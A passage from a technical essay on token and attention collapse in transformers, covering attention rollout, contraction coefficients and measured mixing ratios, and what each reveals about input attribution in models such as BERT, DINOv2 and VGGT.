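where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the $n$ tokens, so $t$ is 1 when all tokens are identical. With random weights, each position attends about equally to itself and everything before it. Neighbouring positions therefore receive almost the same average, and similarity rises from layer to layer. For a text of 2,048 tokens and standard starting weights, their formula gives a rise from 0.5 to about 0.526 in a single attention step. MLPs lower similarity, but only slightly. When the researchers subtracted the even average from the attention weights, most of the rise disappeared.

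Pre-norm networks have the same tendency, but it weakens as the residual stream grows. Once the stream's squared length has increased tenfold, the same attention step adds only about 0.003.

The second stage explains why training doesn't undo the damage. After normalization, a small change to a long vector has less effect than the same change to a short one. When the tokens have collapsed, training makes the vectors longer, so the gradient shrinks on its way back through each normalization step. If each block passes on 80% of the gradient, about 0.01% is left after 40 blocks. In the collapsing run, the gradients in the early layers fell by orders of magnitude within ten training steps, while those in later layers changed much less. Pre-norm avoids this because its residual connection bypasses the normalization. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain what triggers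 the collapse at a particular step.

Gradient attribution follows the same route back to the input, so its scores would probably shrink too. If they all shrank by the same factor, each token's share of the total would stay the same. Wang and colleagues sum the gradient over all tokens, so their measurements can't show whether the shares change.

### Similar tokens in models that work

Models that train successfully can contain groups of nearly identical tokens. In *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, Masumura and Taki (2025) compared all pairs of tokens in GPT-2 Medium, trained on Wikipedia text, and in ViT-B, an image model trained on CIFAR100. In every layer they plotted, the most common cosine similarity was 1, although many pairs were much less similar. They call this partial rank collapse.

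They then changed the attention step so that each layer also used the attention scores of earlier layers. The peak at 1 disappeared, and GPT-2's perplexity fell from 20.9 to 19.6. (Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) This doesn't prove that the similar tokens had been harmful, because the change could have improved attention in other ways.

By contrast, Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, found a low average cosine similarity in every layer of a ViT-B trained on ImageNet. The training data and methods differed, but both results could hold even for the same model. If 30 of 100 tokens are identical and the other 70 are at right angles to them and to each other, the average similarity over all pairs is only 0.09, but the distribution of similarities still has a clear peak at 1. Dovonon and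 colleagues likewise found that some trained models smooth their tokens and others don't.

A large average vector can also exaggerate how similar tokens are. If many vectors of length 1 are at right angles to each other, adding the same vector of length 3, at right angles to them all, raises the cosine similarity of each pair from 0 to 0.9 without changing the differences between them. For this reason, *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) computes the similarity both before and after subtracting the average token.

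Rank has a similar weakness, because a single long token vector can make it low even when the tokens are not alike. For example, 100 token vectors at right angles to each other have a stable rank of 1.0001 if one has length 1,000 and the rest have length 1. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that in six language models, the entropy of the representations dropped sharply in the layers where the first token's vector became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer. *ShiftRAG* (2026) found that in Gemma2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3.1-8B, the covariance between tokens generally rose with depth, and the effective rank fell or stayed low in the later layers. These results may reflect real alignment, but one long vector could also lower the rank, and covariance also rises when vectors get longer, as they tend to do in pre-norm models.

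None of these measurements traces a token back to the input. If two positions hold the same vector, anything later layers compute from that vector alone will be the same at both. But we can't infer from this which input tokens influenced the vector, or whether the two positions would respond in the same way to a change in the input.

### Looking for the predicted clusters

The theory that treats tokens as particles on a sphere predicts that similar tokens form groups, and it has come closer to real models. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to causal attention and proves that, under certain conditions, each token ends up in one of two clusters on opposite sides of the sphere. The value matrix must be symmetric, with a positive largest eigenvalue and eigenvectors that stay the same in all layers. The model has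 one head and no MLPs.

Its limit would be bad for attribution, though it is reached only with infinitely many layers. The value matrix alone determines where the two clusters are, so the only information left in a token is which cluster it belongs to, and a small change in the input would almost never alter that.

Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, added trainable MLPs to a model with infinitely many tokens and random noise. They found that attention first pulls the tokens into a cluster, the tokens stay near it through the middle layers, and the MLPs can push them away from it in the last layers. The MLPs do this late because training penalizes large MLP weights. Counteracting attention in every layer would require large weights, while a short push at the end is enough to improve the output.

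*Part 1*, a 2026 post subtitled "Do Metastable Token Clusters exist in Trained Transformers?", tested the theory on seven trained models: four sizes of GPT-2, BERT and two sizes of ALBERT. ALBERT applies the same layer repeatedly, so it can run for more layers than it had in training. The prompts included English prose, source code and mathematical notation. Clusters formed in every model on every real prompt and often lasted for several layers.

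Tokens merged much more in some models than in others. In the smallest GPT-2, 87% to 97% of token pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 on long prompts. In the larger ALBERT, the figure stayed below about 30% even after 48 layers, while the smaller ALBERT eventually collapsed almost completely. The theory predicts the opposite, that tokens merge faster in models with longer vectors, but this is only one pair of models. The test also didn't subtract the average token, so a large shared vector may account for some of the similarity.

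The theory fails more seriously in its prediction about energy, the sum of $e^{b\,x_i\cdot x_j}$ over all pairs of tokens. If attention only pulls tokens together, this sum must rise in every layer. It fell in at least one layer for every model and prompt, so some layers push tokens apart, as the trained MLPs do in the model of Isobe and colleagues.

The post also reports no clustering in an untrained ALBERT and concludes that networks learn to form clusters. The absence of clusters is weak evidence for this unless we know that the tokens stayed apart, because tokens that have all merged into one point don't form separate clusters either. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) proves that random starting weights can prevent such a merger, but the proof relies on new random weights in each layer, and ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer.

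The experiments measure only where the vectors lie, so they don't show whether the positions in a cluster share an explanation. The post explicitly makes no claim about the model's outputs.

### Attention can collapse on its own

An attention matrix contains the weights a head gives to each position, and it can collapse even if the representations don't. If all its rows are equal, the head adds the same vector at every position, which leaves the differences between positions unchanged. Suppose two positions hold the numbers 5 and 2 and both attend only to the first token. If that token's value is 0.01, the positions end up with 5.01 and 2.01, so the representations hardly change even though attention has collapsed completely. The two numbers would become alike relative to their size only if the value were much larger.

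Nearly identical tokens always make attention almost even, as *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) also points out. Hofmann and Mäder's collapsed networks fit this pattern.

Near-collapse of attention is common in trained language models. In *When Attention Collapses*, Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) counted the directions needed to capture 90% of the sum of an attention matrix's squared singular values. They averaged over 100 texts of 100 tokens each and took the highest count among the heads in each layer. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the count was close to one in 22 of the last 24 layers. In Llama-3 8B, about 500 of 1,024 heads had nearly rank-one attention, but they were spread across layers that also contained heads that had not collapsed.

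Measurements by Sanyal and colleagues show that such heads usually put most of their weight on a single column, the first token, although the paper in one place describes them as averaging almost evenly over the text. This is expected in a model that generates text, where the first position can attend only to itself. The rows of an attention matrix sum to one, so if the rank is exactly one, they must all be equal, and every other position must also give all its attention to the first token. Perfectly even attention to all earlier tokens would fail their test, because for 100 tokens its leading direction captures less than 78% of the matrix.

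Attention spread evenly over a text blends the whole text into every position, whereas attention concentrated on the first token blends in only that token and may add almost nothing. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) shows that a head that puts all its attention on one token can leave the residual stream unchanged only if that token's value vector is close to zero. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes heads that attend mostly to the first token and can be removed with almost no effect on the model. An attention map from such a head would make the first token look like nearly the only influence, although it contributes almost nothing.

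Sanyal and colleagues also argue that layers with collapsed attention have learned little. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2, initialized a smaller model with four of its layers, and trained that model for 100,000 steps.

| Starting point | Average rank of attention | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–4 | 8.4 | 3.22 |
| Layers 5–8 | 9.5 | 3.19 |
| Layers 9–12 | 1.2 | 3.23 |
| Random weights | – | 3.25 |

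The collapsed layers did worst of the three groups, but only 0.01 worse than the first four layers. The gap between early and collapsed layers was much clearer in larger models. But this test measures how useful a layer is as a starting point for another model, not what the layer does in its own model. The stronger result is that a 24-layer model that started from the early layers of GPT-2 XL matched the loss of the full 48-layer model. If late layers with collapsed attention add little, they also mix few tokens, which would make attribution easier.

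### Uniform attention in VGGT

VGGT is a vision transformer that reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from many images. Some of its layers attend within each image and others across all images. *Analyzing the Mechanism of Attention Collapse in VGGT from a Dynamics Perspective* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that different tokens attend to different regions in the early layers but to nearly the same regions in the late ones. It also reports that the problem worsens with the number of images and that reconstruction errors build up beyond a few hundred.

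They explain this with a theory in which all tokens converge to a single point. It leaves out residual connections and normalization, the two parts most likely to prevent that. It also bounds the rank of the attention matrix in layer $\ell$ by

$$r + C e^{-a\ell/N}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens, $r$ is usually 1, and $C$ and $a$ are constants. By this formula, the rank falls more slowly when there are more tokens, which is the opposite of what they report. With 24 layers and 10,000 tokens, the exponent is only $-0.0024a$, so the bound would hardly move unless $a$ is very large.

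The theory is also meant to explain why merging similar tokens helps. Merging each group of $d$ tokens into one leaves $N/d$ tokens, for which the formula predicts faster collapse. Li and colleagues instead replace $N$ with $dN$ and so predict slower collapse. In their tests with 500 images, merging did raise the entropy and effective rank of the attention matrices. On average, entropy was within 2% of their predictions and effective rank within 8%. But this agreement doesn't make the derivation valid, because the formula predicts the opposite effect when $N/d$ is used.

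Other researchers describe VGGT's attention differently. *FastVGGT* (2025), which introduced the merging method for this model, found that different tokens have very similar attention maps at every stage, not just in late layers. *Block-Sparse Global Attention for Efficient Multi-View Geometry Transformers* (2025) found that attention across images is concentrated on a few pairs of tokens that show matching points in the scene. Such concentrated attention would be useful evidence about how the model works, whereas evenly spread attention would not be. Each description could be right for different layers or heads.

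Li and colleagues measured only the attention matrices, so they can't show that the representations collapsed or that all image patches influence the result equally. Even if every position attends to the same few tokens in one layer, we still need the earlier layers to find out what those tokens contain.

### When smoothing helps

Zhang and Papyan argue that making tokens more alike is not necessarily harmful. In some of the heads in each layer, they replaced the weighted average of the tokens with the difference between the receiving token and that average. These Laplacian heads, as they call them, let the network learn either to smooth the tokens or to separate them. If a token has the value 5 and the average is 3, the difference is 2. A learned weight of −0.5 then moves the token to 4, closer to the average, while a weight of 0.5 moves it to 6, further away.

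Laplacian heads improved results in nearly every test:

| Task | Ordinary heads | Best number of Laplacian heads | All heads Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, ViT-B | 81.5% | 82.7% (3 of 12) | 82.3% |
| CIFAR100 accuracy, ViT-B | 75.1% | 77.0% (12 of 12) | 77.0% |
| Language model, 1.45 billion parameters, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.679 (15 of 15) | 0.679 |
| Image segmentation score after training without labels, ViT-S | 30.3 | 32.1 (3 of 6) | 30.0 |

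In the ImageNet models, the late layers also made the tokens more alike. In the last layer, tokens from the same image differed less and the classes were further apart. This suits classification, since all patches of a picture of a cat should lead to the answer "cat". A language model has to predict a different word at almost every position, so complete smoothing would ruin its predictions. In the language models, the tokens within a text were concentrated in fewer directions, but those followed by different words became easier to tell apart.

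The experiments show that smoother networks can perform better, but not that the smoothing caused the improvement. On ImageNet, tokens became more alike each time the number of Laplacian heads increased, but accuracy was highest with only three. In the segmentation test, which requires a label for every part of the image, replacing all the heads did not improve the results.

Useful smoothing can still make attribution harder. If every patch in the last layer represents "cat", scores for those patches won't show where the cat is. Scores for the original patches might, because the information that all the patches now share could have come from the cat's patches. Zhang and Papyan compare tokens with each other and with the correct labels, but these comparisons can't show where that information came from.

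## Attention rollout: when every position gets the same explanation

Attention rollout tries to trace the contents of each position back to the input using only the attention weights. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema start from a simplified layer that adds attention's averages directly to the residual stream. It turns the representations $X$ into $(I + A)X$, where $A$ is the attention matrix, averaged over the heads, and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection. Each row of $I + A$ sums to two, so they halve it, and then multiply the results for all $L$ layers:

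$$\tilde{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} I + \tfrac{1}{2} A_\ell, \qquad R = \tilde{A}_L \cdots \tilde{A}_2 \tilde{A}_1$$

Row $i$ of $R$ is the explanation of position $i$. It gives every input token a share, and the shares sum to one. Each route from a token up through the layers to position $i$ adds the product of the weights along it to that token's share, as in lazy random walks on graphs, except that here the attention weights set the probability of each step.

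Abnar and Zuidema tried this on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key". Above the third layer, the model's attention was almost uniform. They replaced each token in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word and ranked the tokens by how much this changed the probability of the correct answer. Over 2,000 sentences, rollout had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with this ranking, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's attention. On a sentiment task with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the result was much weaker, with correlations with gradient scores of 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for the last layer's attention.

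Researchers still use rollout with the same halving. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to an image classifier and points out that the scores don't depend on which class the model predicts. The scores describe what reaches the final position, regardless of how the model then uses it.

### Why products of mixing matrices contract

Multiplying many such matrices tends to make the rows of the product equal, and the contraction coefficient measures how far this has gone. To compute it, take two rows of a mixing matrix $P$ and add up, over all tokens, the smaller of the two weights. This sum is the overlap of the rows. The coefficient is one minus the smallest overlap between any two rows, which is also half the largest total difference:

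$$\kappa(P) = 1 - \min_{i,k} \sum_j \min(P_{ij}, P_{kj}) = \frac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_j |P_{ij} - P_{kj}|$$

For example, the rows (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) overlap by 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. If no other two rows overlap less, the coefficient is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

Suppose each token holds a number and every position averages the numbers with these weights. The overlapping 70% of the weight contributes the same amount to both averages, so only the remaining 30% can make them differ. The difference is greatest if one position puts its 30% on the largest number and the other puts it on the smallest, so the averages differ by at most 0.3 times the original range. The same argument works for every pair of rows, so one mixing step multiplies the range of the numbers by at most $\kappa(P)$. A second step with a matrix $Q$ multiplies the range by at most $\kappa(Q)$.

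This limits the coefficient of the product too. Take the two rows of $QP$ that differ most, and give the number 1 to every token that has more weight in the first row than in the second, and 0 to all other tokens. The numbers start with a range of 1. After both steps, the averages at these two positions differ by exactly $\kappa(QP)$, and we already know that this difference is at most $\kappa(Q)\kappa(P)$. Therefore

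$$\kappa(QP) \le \kappa(Q)\,\kappa(P)$$

If twelve layers each have a coefficient of 0.8, their product has a coefficient of at most 0.07. When every position can attend to every other, softmax makes every weight positive, so each layer's coefficient is below 1. This alone doesn't guarantee that the product's coefficient goes to zero, because the layers' coefficients could approach 1 in later layers.

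### An explanation that depends on a constant

The simplest case to work out is one where every row of every attention matrix is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Write $r$ for the weight on the residual connection, which is one half in standard rollout. Averaging a second time with $A$ changes nothing, because all positions already hold the same average, so the product of $L$ layers is

$$\big(rI + (1-r)A\big)^L = r^L I + (1 - r^L)A$$

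Only the fraction $r^L$ of the weight is specific to a position, and $r^L$ is also the contraction coefficient of the product. After twelve layers, 1/4096 of the weight is still specific to a position if $r = 0.5$, and 28% if $r = 0.9$.

| Residual weight | Specific to the position | Explanation of position 1 | Explanation of position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 |
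| 0.9 | 28% | 0.713, 0.215, 0.072 | 0.431, 0.215, 0.354 |
| 0.99 | 89% | 0.955, 0.034, 0.011 | 0.068, 0.034, 0.898 |

*Rollout over twelve layers with the same attention weights throughout.*

The attention weights are the same in all three cases. With a residual weight of 0.9, the most important token for position 3 is token 1, and with 0.99 it is token 3 by a wide margin. The residual weight therefore determines whether the positions have the same explanation and which token ranks first for position 3.

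The value of one half comes from making the rows sum to one while assuming, without measurement, that attention's result counts as much as the existing representation. We can't check this assumption from the attention matrix, since it contains no information about the lengths of the vectors. In Dong and colleagues' example of a network with zero value weights, attention adds nothing and every output depends only on its own token, yet rollout would still show mixing in every layer.

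Rollout's assumption about residual weights matters. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) compared rollout with gradient measurements in ten language models on three text collections. The influence that standard rollout assigns would have to be moved, on average, by 60% of the text's length to match the measurements. With residual weights measured in each layer, the distance was 9%.

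### What a shared explanation still tells us

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, proved that a small contraction coefficient puts the whole rollout close to a single shared row. They take this row, $v$, to be the average of all the rows of $R$, and show that for $d$ tokens

$$\kappa(R) \le \max_i \sum_j |R_{ij} - v_j| \le 2\,\frac{d-1}{d}\,\kappa(R)$$

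The upper limit follows from the definition. Any two rows have a total difference of at most $2\kappa(R)$, so no row can differ from the average of all the rows by more than that. The factor $(d-1)/d$ appears because the average includes the row itself.

The shared row can still distinguish between inputs. The coefficient is zero both when every row spreads its weight evenly and when every row puts all its weight on the first token, and the theorem doesn't determine which of these a network will resemble. The entry $v_j$ is the share of token $j$ in the explanation of an average position, so it can rank the tokens by their overall weight, but it can't show that one position drew on a token and another didn't.

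This is no loss if the model makes only one prediction for the whole input. In Biccari and colleagues' experiments, the models average the final representations of all positions and compute one prediction from the result. Rollout's explanation of that average is exactly $v$, no matter how much the individual rows differ.

A shared row also makes the rollout insensitive to the upper layers, in these models too. Once the lower layers' rollout has equal rows, each layer above only averages those rows, which leaves them unchanged. If the rows are nearly equal, with a coefficient of 0.001, all the layers above together can move at most 0.1% of the weight in any row. An upper layer could therefore attend entirely to one decisive word and hardly change the rollout.

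Some evidence suggests that shared rows pick out important tokens. In *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025) multiplied a single attention matrix by itself until its rows became equal, and called the resulting row TokenRank. Adding the identity matrix, as rollout does, slows this process but doesn't change the final row. To test the scores, they progressively blocked attention to the highest-ranked image patches in several image classifiers. In their DINOv2 classifiers, accuracy during the test averaged 64% of its original level, compared with 71% when they ranked patches by the attention each received directly and 89% when they picked patches at random. In ordinary ViT classifiers, TokenRank's advantage over direct attention was tiny, at 26% against 27%.

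These results apply to one attention matrix at a time. When the layers differ, the residual weight also affects the shared row. Suppose all positions attend only to token 1 in the lower of two layers and only to token 2 in the upper one. Token 1 then has $1/r$ times the weight of token 2 in the part of the rollout that all positions share. This ratio is 2 for a residual weight of 0.5 and about 1.1 for a residual weight of 0.9.

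### Transformers that predict age

Biccari and colleagues trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, such as glucose and albumin. Each measurement was one token. They trained three networks at each depth on data from 12,744 people and averaged the results. They computed a rollout for every person in the test set and averaged the rollouts into one matrix per network.

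| Layers | Contraction coefficient | Coefficient times $2^L$ | Average error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 1.4 | 5.89 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 1.5 | 5.95 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 1.6 | 5.91 |
| 15 | 0.000054 | 1.8 | 5.94 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 1.6 | 5.96 |

The coefficient fell by a factor of about 100,000 between 3 and 20 layers, while the prediction error hardly changed. With 11 layers, the explanation of every measurement already differed from the shared row by at most 0.0011 in total.

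The third column shows where the decline comes from. If all positions attended identically, only the route that skips attention in every layer would distinguish them, and the coefficient would be $2^{-L}$. The measured values are only 1.4 to 1.8 times as large, so the positions attended in nearly the same way, and the coefficient declines at close to the rate that the constant residual weight of one half would produce by itself. With identical attention rows and a residual weight of 0.9, the coefficient after 20 layers would be 0.12 instead of 0.0000015.

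Training changed the shared row. The shares of the 72 measurements differed from an even split by an average of 1.8% in untrained networks and 13% to 16% in trained ones. The trained networks still spread the weight fairly evenly. Biccari and colleagues compared only the shared rows of trained and untrained networks, not their coefficients, so the experiment can't show whether training made the rows more alike.

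The figure for untrained networks was also the same to six decimal places at every depth from 9 to 20 layers. One would expect this if the same random seeds had given these networks the same lower layers, because the layers above can no longer change the shared row.

It is less clear how much the shared row explains about the predictions. Biccari and colleagues also computed gradient scores with GradientExplainer, a tool that approximates SHAP values by averaging gradients relative to a set of reference people. On average, rollout and GradientExplainer shared 3 to 4.7 of their top six measurements, depending on the depth, while two random selections of six from the 72 measurements would share only 0.5. But over all 72, the rank correlation between the methods was close to zero at every depth. Random variation between training runs can't explain this, because rollout rankings from different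 runs correlated at about 0.65 to 0.80.

On a second, ChatGPT-generated dataset with 18 measurements, the two rankings agreed moderately at several depths. Gradient scores can also be wrong, so the disagreement doesn't prove that rollout is at fault. Testing this would require changing the measurements that rollout ranks highly and seeing whether the predicted age changes. Biccari and colleagues didn't do this, and they present rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not as a faithful attribution. They treat the known links between health and several of the top measurements, including albumin and LDL cholesterol, only as a plausibility check.

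### When the bound for a layer is exact

Biccari and colleagues also proved a limit on how strongly each layer's attention can hold rollout's rows apart:

$$\kappa\left(\tfrac{1}{2}I + \tfrac{1}{2}A\right) \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa(A)$$

Multiplying these limits over all layers gives an upper limit on the whole rollout's coefficient. For example, if each of 24 attention matrices has a coefficient of 0.5, the rollout's coefficient is at most $0.75^{24}$, which is about 0.001. They also proved a lower limit for a single layer. With 72 tokens, the coefficient of $\tfrac{1}{2}I + \tfrac{1}{2}A$ can't be below 0.49, because half of each position's weight stays on its own token.

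In *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, Przemysław Rola worked out when the upper limit for a layer is exact. It is exact if, in the pair of positions whose attention differs most, each position attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. If several pairs tie for the largest difference, only one of them needs to meet this condition. The residual connection adds weight to each position's own token. If the position already gives that token more weight than the other position does, this widens the gap between the two positions' attention rows. Otherwise, it closes part of the gap.

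In the extreme case, two tokens attend only to each other. Their attention rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the attention matrix has a coefficient of 1 and the limit for the layer is also 1. But averaging with the identity matrix turns both rows into (0.5, 0.5), so the layer's true coefficient is 0. The residual connection makes the two tokens' explanations identical, although attention alone would keep them completely different.

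Random matrices meet the condition only 24% to 30% of the time. To see how often trained models do, Rola tested every layer on 512 images or passages of text per model. For models that process tables, he used 4,000 rows per trained network. He ran the tests once on content tokens alone (image patches, words or table columns) and once with special tokens included, such as the separators in BERT-like models and the registers in DINOv2, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image.

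| Model | Exact, content tokens only | Exact, all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, three sizes (images) | 99.9–100% | 82–91% |
| DeiT-B (images) | 91% | 91% |
| ViT-B/16 (images) | 64% | 64% |
| RoBERTa (text) | 99.7% | 90% |
| DistilBERT (text) | 100% | 97% |
| FT-Transformer (tables) | 11–44% | 10–32% |

Where the limit wasn't exact, it was usually close for the image models. In the median such case, it overstated attention's part of the coefficient by 1.6% in DeiT-B and 3.7% in ViT-B/16. For the FT-Transformers trained on California house prices, which have only eight columns to attend to, the overstatement was 23% to 38%. Rola doesn't know why the overstatement varies so much between trained models.

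The bound for the whole rollout can be loose even when the limit for each layer is exact. Suppose the positions in the upper layer differ only in how they divide their weight between tokens 1 and 2, and the lower layer has given those two tokens the same mixture. The differences in the upper layer then have no effect, even though both layers may have large coefficients. For the three sizes of DINOv2, the bound averaged 0.44, 0.36 and 0.065, while the coefficients of the averaged rollouts were 0.093, 0.075 and 0.0022. So although a small bound proves that the explanations are alike, they can also be alike when the bound is large.

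A large coefficient is also weak evidence that explanations vary, because it depends only on the two most different rows. With special tokens included, a single register or class token determined the coefficient in about half of DINOv2's layers, and excluding that token lowered the coefficient by up to 0.16. One register could keep the coefficient high even if all the image patches had nearly the same explanation.

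Rola left out models that generate text. In these models, the first position can attend only to itself, so the coefficient mostly reflects how strongly the other positions attend to the first few tokens. Abnar and Zuidema had already warned that rollout would favour early tokens in such models.

### A collapsed rollout of a working model

The 0.0022 figure comes from DINOv2-L, a 24-layer image model trained without labels. By the theorem of Biccari and colleagues, the averaged explanation of every patch is then within 0.0044 of one shared row. If each patch's final representation were the mixture that rollout describes, the patches would be almost interchangeable. But Rola points out that other researchers have used DINOv2's patch representations to label the objects in an image pixel by pixel and to estimate how far away each part of a scene is. Neither task would be possible with interchangeable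 patches.

The coefficient is small partly because of averaging over 512 images. If a patch draws mostly on its left neighbour in one image and on its right neighbour in another, the average shows neither preference. In the middle-sized DINOv2, the median coefficient of a layer's attention ranged from 0.43 to 0.94 for individual images, but from 0.19 to 0.78 after averaging the attention over images. The rollout coefficient could therefore be higher than 0.0022 for every individual image. But the upper bound of 0.065 is an average of bounds for individual images, so two patches in a typical image can differ in only a few percent of their weight.

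Attention in DINOv2-L varies a good deal from patch to patch. The model's coefficient is about 37,000 times $2^{-24}$, while the corresponding factor in the age models was below two. Rollout is still almost the same for all patches.

Several parts of the model that rollout omits could keep the patches' representations distinct. The most obvious is LayerScale, a set of learned multipliers that DINOv2 applies to the outputs of attention and the MLP before adding them to the residual stream. If these multipliers are small, the true residual weight is well above one half. In the example with identical attention rows, after 24 layers, 0.000006% of the weight is still specific to a position if the residual weight is 0.5, compared with 29% if it is 0.95. Each entry of a patch's vector has its own multiplier, so no single residual weight would be right for all of them.

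The value and output weights could matter just as much. Rollout's weights are never negative and always sum to one, so it cannot represent a layer pushing tokens apart, as real layers can. The two-token example based on the theory of Dovonon and colleagues used attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and an eigenvalue of −0.5. Over ten layers, the difference between the tokens grew 357-fold relative to their average. With the same attention weights, rollout would show the difference shrinking to 0.6% of its original size.

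MLPs and normalization could also enlarge whatever small differences remain. An MLP that subtracts 1 and multiplies the result by 500 turns the nearly equal values 1.000 and 1.002 into 0 and 1. If all the patches share a large component with equal entries, LayerNorm removes it and leaves the differences. Rola didn't test which of these parts is responsible in DINOv2-L.

DINOv2-L's results show that its patches differ in which inputs influence them, because the correct labels depend on the image. If a cat moves from left to right, the label "cat" has to move with it. Adding a fixed vector for each position can't explain this. As the three-token example showed, it makes the outputs differ without changing how they depend on the input, so distinct representations alone don't prove distinct explanations. Even if every patch held the same summary of the whole image and used its position to look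 up its own label, a change to one patch would affect that patch's output more than the others, so identical explanations would still be wrong.

The failure therefore counts against rollout, a simplified model of the network that predicted a collapse that didn't happen. Rola describes this as a caution about the whole approach, including his own use of it. The coefficient of 0.0022 reflects an assumed constant and the parts of the network that the calculation leaves out, so it doesn't show that DINOv2-L stopped distinguishing between its patches.

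The same caution applies to the age models, where rollout comes much closer to complete collapse. Biccari and colleagues didn't measure how similar the representations in those models were. The steady accuracy doesn't show that the representations stayed distinct, because a model that averages them across all positions before predicting could remain accurate even if they had become identical.

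## How much of each token remains, and whether the input can be recovered

Rollout assumes that half of a layer's output at each position comes from the residual connection. Anyone with access to the model can measure the actual share. They can also test whether the original token, or the whole text, can still be recovered from the representations after many layers of mixing.

### The mixing ratio

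Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, calculated how much each position contributes to the output of an attention step in BERT and in RoBERTa, a similar model. Attention adds up one weighted vector from each position, and the residual connection adds the receiving position's own previous representation, so the sum splits into one part per position. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation of the whole sum, which is a fixed number for a given text. Each part can therefore be normalized separately by subtracting its own mean and dividing by that number. The normalized parts add up to the output, apart from a constant vector.

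The mixing ratio compares the total from all other positions, $c_i$, with the position's own part, $o_i$:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert c_i \rVert}{\lVert c_i \rVert + \lVert o_i \rVert}$$

Suppose a position gives 90% of its attention to other tokens, but the vector they contribute has length 1 and the position's own contribution has length 4. The mixing ratio is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, although someone reading only the attention map would estimate 90%.

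Kobayashi and colleagues averaged the ratio over all layers and positions for 992 passages from Wikipedia and compared it with simpler calculations:

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights and an assumed residual weight of one half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
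| Vector lengths and the actual residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same with normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The ratio rollout assumes is more than double the measured one. No constant would be right at every position, since the ratio in BERT ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%. It was relatively high in the middle and later layers at positions where a placeholder hid the word, because BERT has to work out the hidden word from its context. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the average is low partly because, at most other positions, BERT's training rewards it for reproducing the word already there. This explanation doesn't apply to models that generate text, which have to predict the next word at every position.

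Even a low ratio per layer adds up to a lot of mixing. If a position kept 81.2% of its representation in each of BERT's twelve layers, only $0.812^{12}$, or 8%, would have stayed there throughout. The ratio that rollout assumes would leave 0.03%. BERT-large had a lower average ratio, 15%, but over its 24 layers this leaves only 2%. These figures are rough, because the ratio varies between layers and the lengths of vectors don't multiply exactly.

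The ratio can also miss influence. If two other tokens contribute opposite vectors, the vectors cancel and $c_i$ is zero, yet removing either token would change the output. The calculation also ignores the MLP, which can enlarge a small part of the vector or suppress a large one.

### Extending the measurement to the whole model

The second half of each BERT layer consists of the MLP, another residual connection and another normalization step. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) includes this residual connection and normalization but leaves out the MLP's output, because a nonlinear function of a sum doesn't split into one part per token. It measures the length of each token's part in every layer and multiplies the resulting tables over all layers, as rollout does with attention weights.

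To test the scores, they compared them with gradient times input in versions of BERT trained for three classification tasks. Rollout's rank correlation with the gradient scores was between −0.24 and 0.13. Replacing the assumed residual weight with measured weights raised the correlation to between 0.19 and 0.53, and GlobEnc reached 0.72 to 0.78. GlobEnc and the other attention-based methods together took five seconds for 256 sentences, while computing gradients between all pairs of positions took about two hours.

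Including the first normalization step without the second gave correlations of only −0.21 to 0.08, much worse than including neither. Modarressi and colleagues found that both steps give a few entries of the vector extreme weights, and that the weights in one step tend to counteract those in the other. The last row of the table above includes only the first step, which casts some doubt on it. The row before it doesn't have this problem and is almost as low.

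ALTI, a method from Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, replaces length with closeness to the output. If $y_i$ is the output of the attention step at position $i$ and $t_{ij}$ is token $j$'s part of it, the contribution of $j$ is proportional to

$$\max\big(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t_{ij} \rVert_1\big)$$

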